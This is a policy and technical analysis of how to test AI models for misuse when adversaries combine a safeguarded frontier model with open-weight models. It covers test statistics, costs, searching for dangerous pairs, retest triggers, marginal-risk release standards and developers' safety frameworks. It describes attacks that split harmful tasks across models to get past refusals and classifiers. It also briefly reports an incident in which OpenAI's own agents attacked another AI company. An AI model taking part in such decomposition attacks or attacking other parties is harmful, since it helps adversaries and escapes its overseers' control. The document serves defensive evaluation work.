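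In symbols, let M be the set of models and tools available before the release, and let best(M) be the highest success rate an adversary can reach with them on a given budget. The release of a new model, m, adds

gain = best(M ∪ {m}) − best(M)

The true gain can't be negative, but the measured gain can be wrong in either direction, because the tester only knows the best strategies found so far. The gain will look too small if the tester doesn't search hard enough for attacks with the new model, and too large if the tester doesn't search hard enough for attacks without it. It is tempting for developers to search harder on one side, so the tester should report the effort spent on each.

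### Reporting the uncertainty

Each condition uses the same tasks, so the tester should compare them task by task. Let b be the number of tasks on which the combination succeeded and the baseline failed, c the number on which the reverse happened, and n the total. The difference in success rate is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose that on 200 tasks the baseline succeeds 40 times and the combination 60 times, with 30 tasks solved only by the combination (b) and 10 solved only by the baseline (c). The difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true gain is probably between 4 and 16 points. If the tester published only the two success rates, a reader would have to treat them as independent, and the range would widen to between about 2 and 18 points. The tester can avoid this by also publishing b and c, which requires no extra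 testing.

Tasks that share a programming question, as in the vulnerable-code experiment, are related, so the tester should treat the question as the unit of analysis. One way to do this is to repeatedly draw random sets of whole questions and recalculate the difference each time.

### What it costs

The vulnerable-code experiment shows how quickly the number of outputs to test grows. Jones and colleagues tested eight models under five conditions: doing the whole task, doing the split task alone, and editing a program written by each of the three Claude models. With 300 examples, this gives 8 × 5 × 300 = 12,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are repeats in the results table, because pairing a Claude model with itself is the same as having it do the split task alone.

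Generating the outputs is cheap compared with having experts judge them. Jones and colleagues mention another team that spent $200,000 on about 3,500 technical multiple-choice questions, or about $57 each. At that price, 12,000 expert verdicts would cost nearly $690,000, though this is only a rough guide because judging a program differs from writing a question. A tester could save most of the money by having an AI model grade everything and paying experts to check only the most important comparison. If that comparison were between one pair and its best baseline, experts would check 600 outputs for about $34,000.

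Testing agents takes longer because each task needs working databases, file stores and other services, which the tester has to reset afterwards. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, one model took about 15 hours to attempt all 253 tasks as a whole and 36 hours to attempt them split into parts. The tasks had to run one at a time because they would have interfered with one another on the same machine. The researchers ran four of the seven agents once and the three smaller ones three times each. That makes 13 runs of 51 hours, or about four weeks on a single machine.

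And that was with one agent doing every subtask. If a tester could give each of the six subtasks in an average task to any of the seven models, there would be

7⁶ = 117,649

ways to assign the work. At 36 hours each, running them all would take one machine more than 480 years. The number also grows fast with the number of subtasks, from 343 routes for the shortest tasks, which have three, to about 40 million for the longest, which have nine. Adding an eighth model would raise the figure for six subtasks to 262,144, so a single release would more than double the work.

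Nobody needs to run all of these. Suppose the tester takes one new model, three partners and one older frontier model, and fixes a simple rule in advance, such as giving the partner any subtask that the frontier model refuses. The design in the table then needs four runs of whole tasks and eleven of split tasks:

| Runs | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task: new model and three partners | 4 | 60 |
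| Split task, one model: new model and three partners | 4 | 144 |
| New model with each partner | 3 | 108 |
| Partners together, without a frontier model | 1 | 36 |
| Older frontier model with each partner | 3 | 108 |
| Total | 15 | 456 |

One machine would finish the tests in 19 days, and ten machines could run them all three times in less than a week. This estimate excludes generating the models' answers and building the tasks, but it is an ordinary amount of testing for a company that trains frontier models. That exhaustive testing is expensive is a poor reason not to test a few pairs.

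### Searching for the dangerous pairs

A fixed rule tests only a tiny share of the possible routes, so the choice of routes matters. Testing only the most capable models isn't enough, though they are a natural place to start. Two of the strongest agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight* completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same families. Jones and colleagues found that a model can gain from a weaker partner, so they recommend testing against a broad range of models.

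A better way to choose which combinations to test is to measure what each model can do and what it refuses on each subtask separately. For six subtasks and seven models, this takes 42 measurements per task, instead of 117,649 to test every combination. The tester starts each subtask from a correctly prepared workspace, records how often each model completes it, and multiplies the rates to predict which combinations will work best. The prediction ignores how well one model can use another's output, so the tester still has to run the most promising combinations from start to finish.

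Testing in stages also saves work. Two models can split six subtasks in 62 ways, or routes, that give each model at least one. Running every route on 160 tasks would take 9,920 attempts. The tester could instead try all 62 on ten tasks, the best 15 on another 40 and the best four on another 160, for a total of 1,860 attempts. But this sometimes eliminates good routes early. A route that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all of its first ten tasks.

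Testers who pick the best of many routes will also tend to overestimate its success rate. If 20 routes each have a true success rate of 5%, and the tester runs each on 100 tasks, the highest score will be about 9% by chance. The tester should therefore measure the chosen route's final success rate on tasks that weren't used in the search.

A search that finds a working attack shows that the models can be combined for misuse, at least for that task and budget, but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. If a tester tries 300 routes chosen at random from the 117,649 and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of routes work. But 1% is nearly 1,200 routes, and an adversary needs only one. If ten routes worked, 300 random tries would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of them.

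Even this calculation counts only ways to assign fixed subtasks, and an adversary can also divide the task differently. Kaunismaa and colleagues similarly changed their questions while collecting training data from a system with strict classifiers. The system refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless chemistry questions, but a second set yielded 4,035 usable answers that worked about as well for training as answers from an unguarded system. A tester who stopped after the first set would have reported that the classifiers prevented the attack.

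Testers who report finding no dangerous combination should list the partner models they tried, the methods they used to split tasks between models, the number of attempts and the adversary's assumed skill. It would also help to include a pair that a colleague has already shown to work, without telling the testers which one it is. If they miss that pair, their failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

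### Why results expire

A developer may test a model and find no dangerous pair, but that result can be wrong a month later if another company releases a model that can be misused with it. An open-weight model may look safe until a new frontier model gives it better help, as newer models did for Llama in the chemistry experiment. Kaunismaa and colleagues advise developers to repeat their assessments often, and suggest that developers of open-weight models allow for future frontier models when they test before release.

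Jones and colleagues want this testing to continue for as long as a model is in use. Repeating the full test after every release would be wasteful, because most releases change little. The following events seem important enough to justify a retest:

- **A better open-weight partner.** A new open-weight model beats the partner in the last test by a set margin on the relevant subtasks.
- **A better source of help.** Any company releases a frontier model that is clearly stronger in the tested area. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.
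- **New tools or access.** The developer gives its model a browser, longer memory or connections to other software.
- **Looser safeguards.** The developer changes a filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, since these are the requests a combined attack relies on.
- **A better method.** Researchers publish a more effective way to split tasks or to train on another model's answers.
- **A real case.** A provider reports misuse that combined models in a way the last test didn't cover.

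Testers should also repeat the tests after a fixed period, perhaps six months, in case several small changes add up without any one being large enough to prompt a retest. The six-month figure is a judgment.

A retest can be much smaller than the original test. At the speeds reported for DecompBench, adding one partner model would take 87 hours, with 15 for its whole tasks, 36 for its split tasks and 36 for the combination. The tester can reuse the other results if the older models and their safeguards haven't changed. Providers often update models on their own servers, so it is worth repeating a few old tasks to check.

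Comparing each new release only with the models already available can miss risk that builds up gradually. If ten releases in a row each add 2 percentage points to an adversary's success rate, none will exceed a limit of 5 points, but together they add 20. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of modest open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level in this way without any clear jump. Developers should therefore report the total success rate, along with the gain over both the models available today and a fixed set of models from a chosen date.

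### When open-weight models catch up

How long a test result stays valid depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of at least six months and say the gap was closing. The average gap is a rough guide, because an open-weight model may match the best closed ones in programming but be far behind in biology, so testers need to know the gap on the subtasks in question.

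As the gap between the two models narrows, the stronger partner makes better use of the frontier model's help, so the combination works more often. But the partner also becomes able to do the hard part itself, so the frontier model adds less. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, the frontier model's probability of doing the hard part stays at 0.90 while its open-weight partner improves.

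| Partner | Hard part | Harmful part | Partner alone | Combination | Frontier model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.5% | 45% | 42.5 points |
| Better | 0.30 | 0.90 | 27% | 81% | 54 points |
| Nearly level | 0.80 | 0.95 | 76% | 85.5% | 9.5 points |

The combination keeps improving, but the frontier model's contribution rises and then falls. With the last partner, the frontier model's developer could truthfully report that the model adds less than 10 points, even though an adversary now succeeds more than five-sixths of the time. Because a low contribution does not mean a low risk, a report that gives only one of these findings will mislead some readers.

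The second half of this pattern appears in the biology results. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the larger Qwen2.5-72B raised the combined score with GPT-5 by at least 27 points but reduced GPT-5's contribution from between 12 and 23 points to 10. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the two Qwen models because Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the 7B model usually got wrong. GPT-5's 10-point contribution also has a standard error of 5, so its fall is less certain than the rise in the combined score.

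Combination tests will still be useful once open-weight models are as capable as safeguarded ones. Brown and colleagues give three reasons why a safeguarded model could still help an adversary. The two models may have different strengths, with one knowing more and the other reasoning more reliably over a long task. The provider may have connected its model to tools or private data that the adversary lacks. The provider's hardware may also be much faster. In their example, an adversary runs a model at one token per second on a home computer, while the provider runs the same model at 100. An agent that has to try many approaches could do in an hour on the provider's hardware what would take the adversary about four days. To measure this advantage, the test has to limit the open-weight model to hardware the adversary could plausibly own. A developer that runs the open-weight model in its own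 data centre, with no time limit, will overestimate what the adversary can do alone and so underestimate what its own service adds.

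## Release decisions and who is responsible

Suppose a developer runs these tests and finds that its new model passes alone but makes a particular open-weight model much more useful to an adversary. The developer could release the model anyway, restrict the kind of help that raises the success rate, offer that help only to vetted customers, monitor it more closely, or delay the release. To choose, it needs a standard for how much added risk is acceptable and a view about who else should be reducing that risk.

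### Marginal risk as a release standard

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other resources already allow. Under a marginal-risk standard, a developer may release a model if that added risk is small enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend assessing marginal risk in *AI safety is not a model property*. They count existing defences as well as existing tools, so a model that writes persuasive phishing emails adds less risk if spam filters already catch most such emails.

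They and their colleagues had applied this approach to open models and found that the marginal risk was low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities but substantial for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The first finding is too old to apply to current models, but the contrast shows why a developer needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

The standard is fair to developers because they aren't responsible under it for help that anyone could already get elsewhere. It is also demanding, because a model can't pass just by refusing harmful requests. Jones and colleagues point out that even an aligned model could add a lot of risk.

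OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because, according to Wallace and colleagues, a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. But that is also a reason to look beyond the comparison, which covers only the models available on release day.

### Small additions and large totals

A limit on each release can miss risk that builds up gradually, but a cap on the total creates other problems. In a hypothetical example, an adversary starts with a 6% success rate, and five companies then release one model each.

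| Release | Success rate afterwards | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 13% | 3 points | 7 points |
| Third | 17% | 4 points | 11 points |
| Fourth | 21% | 4 points | 15 points |
| Fifth | 24% | 3 points | 18 points |

Under a rule that no release may add more than 5 points to the adversary's success rate, all five models pass and the rate quadruples. A cap of 10 points on the total increase since the start would stop the third model, unless its developer strengthened the safeguards enough to cut its contribution from 4 points to 3. The total would then be at the cap, so no later model could add anything.

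A cap on the total misuse risk from all released models favors whoever releases early, and no company can enforce it on the others. A company that releases third could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the first one did.

When models can be combined, how much each one adds to an adversary's success rate can depend almost entirely on the order in which they come out. In the earlier worked example, the adversary succeeded 1.8% of the time with the frontier model alone, 4.5% with the weak model alone, and 81% with both. Suppose the adversary would never succeed without either model. If the frontier model comes out first, it adds 1.8 percentage points and the weak model then adds 79.2. If the weak model comes out first, it adds 4.5 points and the frontier model then adds 76.5.

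Averaging over both release orders gives each model a share that doesn't depend on which came first. This share, which economists call the Shapley value, is about 39 points for the frontier model and 42 for the weak one. It is a reasonable way to describe how much the harm depends on each model, but a poor guide to blame because it ignores what each developer could have foreseen or prevented. The order should matter for the release decision, since only the second developer can still decide whether the combination becomes available.

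### What OpenAI's frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies' models also affect OpenAI's release decisions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same capability thresholds. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases such a model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and remain more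 protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's clause on rival releases concerns the level of safeguards and comes with conditions. It is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggests in its report that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

Both provisions take into account that other models exist, but neither requires OpenAI to test its model together with one. Under the framework, a rival's unprotected model may justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI. But an attacker could also combine that model with OpenAI's, which is a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI could hardly judge the effect on overall risk without considering such combinations. The committee's review also covers only models that have crossed a threshold themselves, so it would miss a model like Llama 2 70B, which can do little alone but can be used in a combined attack.

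Some parts of the framework do help. To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a company can't excuse a new model by arguing that last year's was nearly as dangerous. OpenAI also tests the capabilities of a version of the model that rarely refuses, which gives a rough idea of how much the model could contribute to a combination. Its safeguards have to address "all plausible known vectors of enabling severe harm". Researchers have written about combined attacks since 2024, so a plain reading of that requirement includes them. Refusals do little against such attacks, so OpenAI would have to rely mostly on monitoring or restricted access.

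In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets a California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the older framework is still the foundation of its approach. The newer one has a lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Risk assessments can continue after release and draw on "insights from other deployed models".

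OpenAI's rules for updating a model's safety report are poorly suited to risks from combinations of models. OpenAI will update the report if something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. Its examples include further training, new uses or integrations of the model, and a serious incident, but not a new model from another company. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update". An attack that combines models can become more dangerous even if OpenAI's model stays the same, because a better model to pair with it may come out.

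OpenAI could fix this without rewriting the framework. When it accepts a model's risk, it already has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It could include among them the release of a stronger open-weight model that could be combined with its own, and retest when that happens.

OpenAI is revising the older framework, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, gives two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's own agents attacked another AI company, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Both reasons concern what OpenAI's models can do without another developer's model.

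OpenAI expected to update its 2025 framework before any model reached Critical. But on 1 September it placed Astra at that level under the existing framework, and no replacement appears to have come out by December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### Other developers and public bodies

Other developers have also made their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another company passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, and committed to acknowledging the overall risk if it did so. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted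 similar ones.

In its January 2025 draft guidance on misuse, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) emphasised marginal risk and asked developers to compare a model's risk with the risk that already exists. The EU Code, published in July 2025, addresses combinations more directly. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's access to tools, including other AI models. A developer could reasonably take this to cover an adversary who uses several models. However, a duty to consider a source of risk is weaker than a duty to run a combined attack and report the success rate.

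### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that better model testing can solve the problem, because most misuse depends on context that the model doesn't have. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link to a harmful page. The model doesn't have access to that page, so it could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

They make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately, then add the misleading context separately. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. Here a person does the harmful part of the split task, so the problem doesn't require a second model.

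They conclude that, with a few exceptions, defences against misuse belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners can catch phishing whoever wrote it, and social media companies can detect and label bot accounts. One exception is AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

The argument is strongest when an attack has to pass through a defended channel and the defender can tolerate occasional failures. A spam filter that misses one email in a hundred is still useful, but a single failure to stop a biological attack could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a would-be attacker also has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen and spread it, and each step is a chance to intervene. Those chances are worth using, but they are a weak reason to remove restrictions on the model.

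Jones and colleagues leave more of the work to developers, who they think should adopt new safety objectives and test repeatedly. A company that hosts its own model can respond to a bad test result by restricting or withdrawing the model, but the developer of an open-weight model has to take most precautions before release.

The proposals also differ on what testing is for. Narayanan and Kapoor think any model can be misused, so red-teaming should give defenders early warning of what adversaries will soon be able to do instead of asking whether misuse is possible. Combination tests suit that purpose because they measure what an adversary can achieve with everything available.

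They would rather have outsiders lead this work, because a developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can. If the attack works and the developer can't prevent it, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that helps attackers. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss shows that developers sometimes do such work and publish it, but the result was reassuring, so the case doesn't show what a company would do with an alarming one.

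### Dividing the responsibility

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns liability to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. They don't apply it to attacks that combine models, where the least-cost avoider depends on how the adversary runs the weak model.

If the weak model runs on a hosting company's servers, the host receives the openly harmful request and is in the best position to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Combined attacks are a good reason for such a rule, although it doesn't help if the adversary runs the weak model on their own hardware.

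Some people would then hold the developer of the open-weight model responsible for supplying the partner. They could argue that the developer knew others could remove the refusals, chose an irreversible release and left everyone else to deal with the consequences. But the adversary could usually have picked another partner. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, four open-weight models did about equally well with GPT-5's help, so removing any one would hardly have hindered the adversary, although removing all four might have. Open weights also let people study a model or keep private data on their own machines, and liability for every later combination could end open-weight releases.

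It seems fairer to hold these developers responsible for risks they could have found by running a combination test before release. A developer that skipped the test would have much less of an excuse than one that ran it and published the result.

The frontier model's provider can also restrict the most useful dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both harmful and harmless uses, to vetted customers. It can do this without anyone else's cooperation, but much of the burden falls on honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers should pay some of society's costs from harmful uses because they profit from the beneficial ones. In 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers do so.

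### Would the standard forbid everything?

The main objection to judging models in combination is that any useful model helps with some part of some harm, so a developer that can release only models that add nothing to any harmful combination may have no useful model to release. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

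Few people propose the absolute standard that this objection rules out. Jones and colleagues want developers to weigh the benefits and risks of each capability. The ability to explain things well, for instance, may do more good than harm.

Many developers of image models block all nudity, since a model can't tell whether the person in a picture has consented. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call this a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Combinations of models make the trade-off worse. To prevent the combined attack that used DALL-E 3, OpenAI would have had to block ordinary pictures of people, which would restrict honest users much more than blocking nudity does.

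Weighing also works only if a developer can restrict one capability without losing others. This may be possible in chemistry, because Kaunismaa and colleagues found in their training experiment that most of the gain came from a narrow area. It is harder in programming, because writing a secure upload script takes the same skills as much ordinary work.

A rough formula shows what a developer would need to know. The harm that a restriction prevents each year is

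N × g × s × H

where N is the number of serious attempts, g is how much the model adds to the success rate, s is the share of that gain that the restriction removes, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose the model adds 5 percentage points, the restriction removes 60% of that, and each success does $1 million of damage. With five attempts a year, the restriction prevents $150,000 of harm. With 500, it prevents $15 million. If it costs honest users $1 million a year, it is worthwhile only above about 33 attempts.

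Experiments so far mostly estimate g, and only for narrow sets of tasks such as 50 biology questions. Nobody has a good estimate of N, because threat reports cover only selected cases that companies detected. The value of s depends on how easily adversaries can switch to a jailbreak or another company's model. Estimating H requires guessing how often a successful test would lead to real damage. The burden on legitimate users is uncertain too. Anthropic can count how often its filters block harmless requests, but that count doesn't measure what a biologist loses when a filter stops an experiment.

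Decisions about catastrophic harms may not require precise data. If one success would do $10 billion of damage, the same restriction would be worthwhile even if someone made an attempt only once a century. But a figure that large can justify restricting almost anything, so the developer should still have to show that the model adds something an adversary can't get elsewhere.

The missing data matter most for harms like fraud and ordinary hacking, where a plausible change in N can reverse the decision. A developer could publish the ranges it assumed and the number of attempts at which its decision would change. In this example, critics could then argue about whether 33 attempts a year is realistic.
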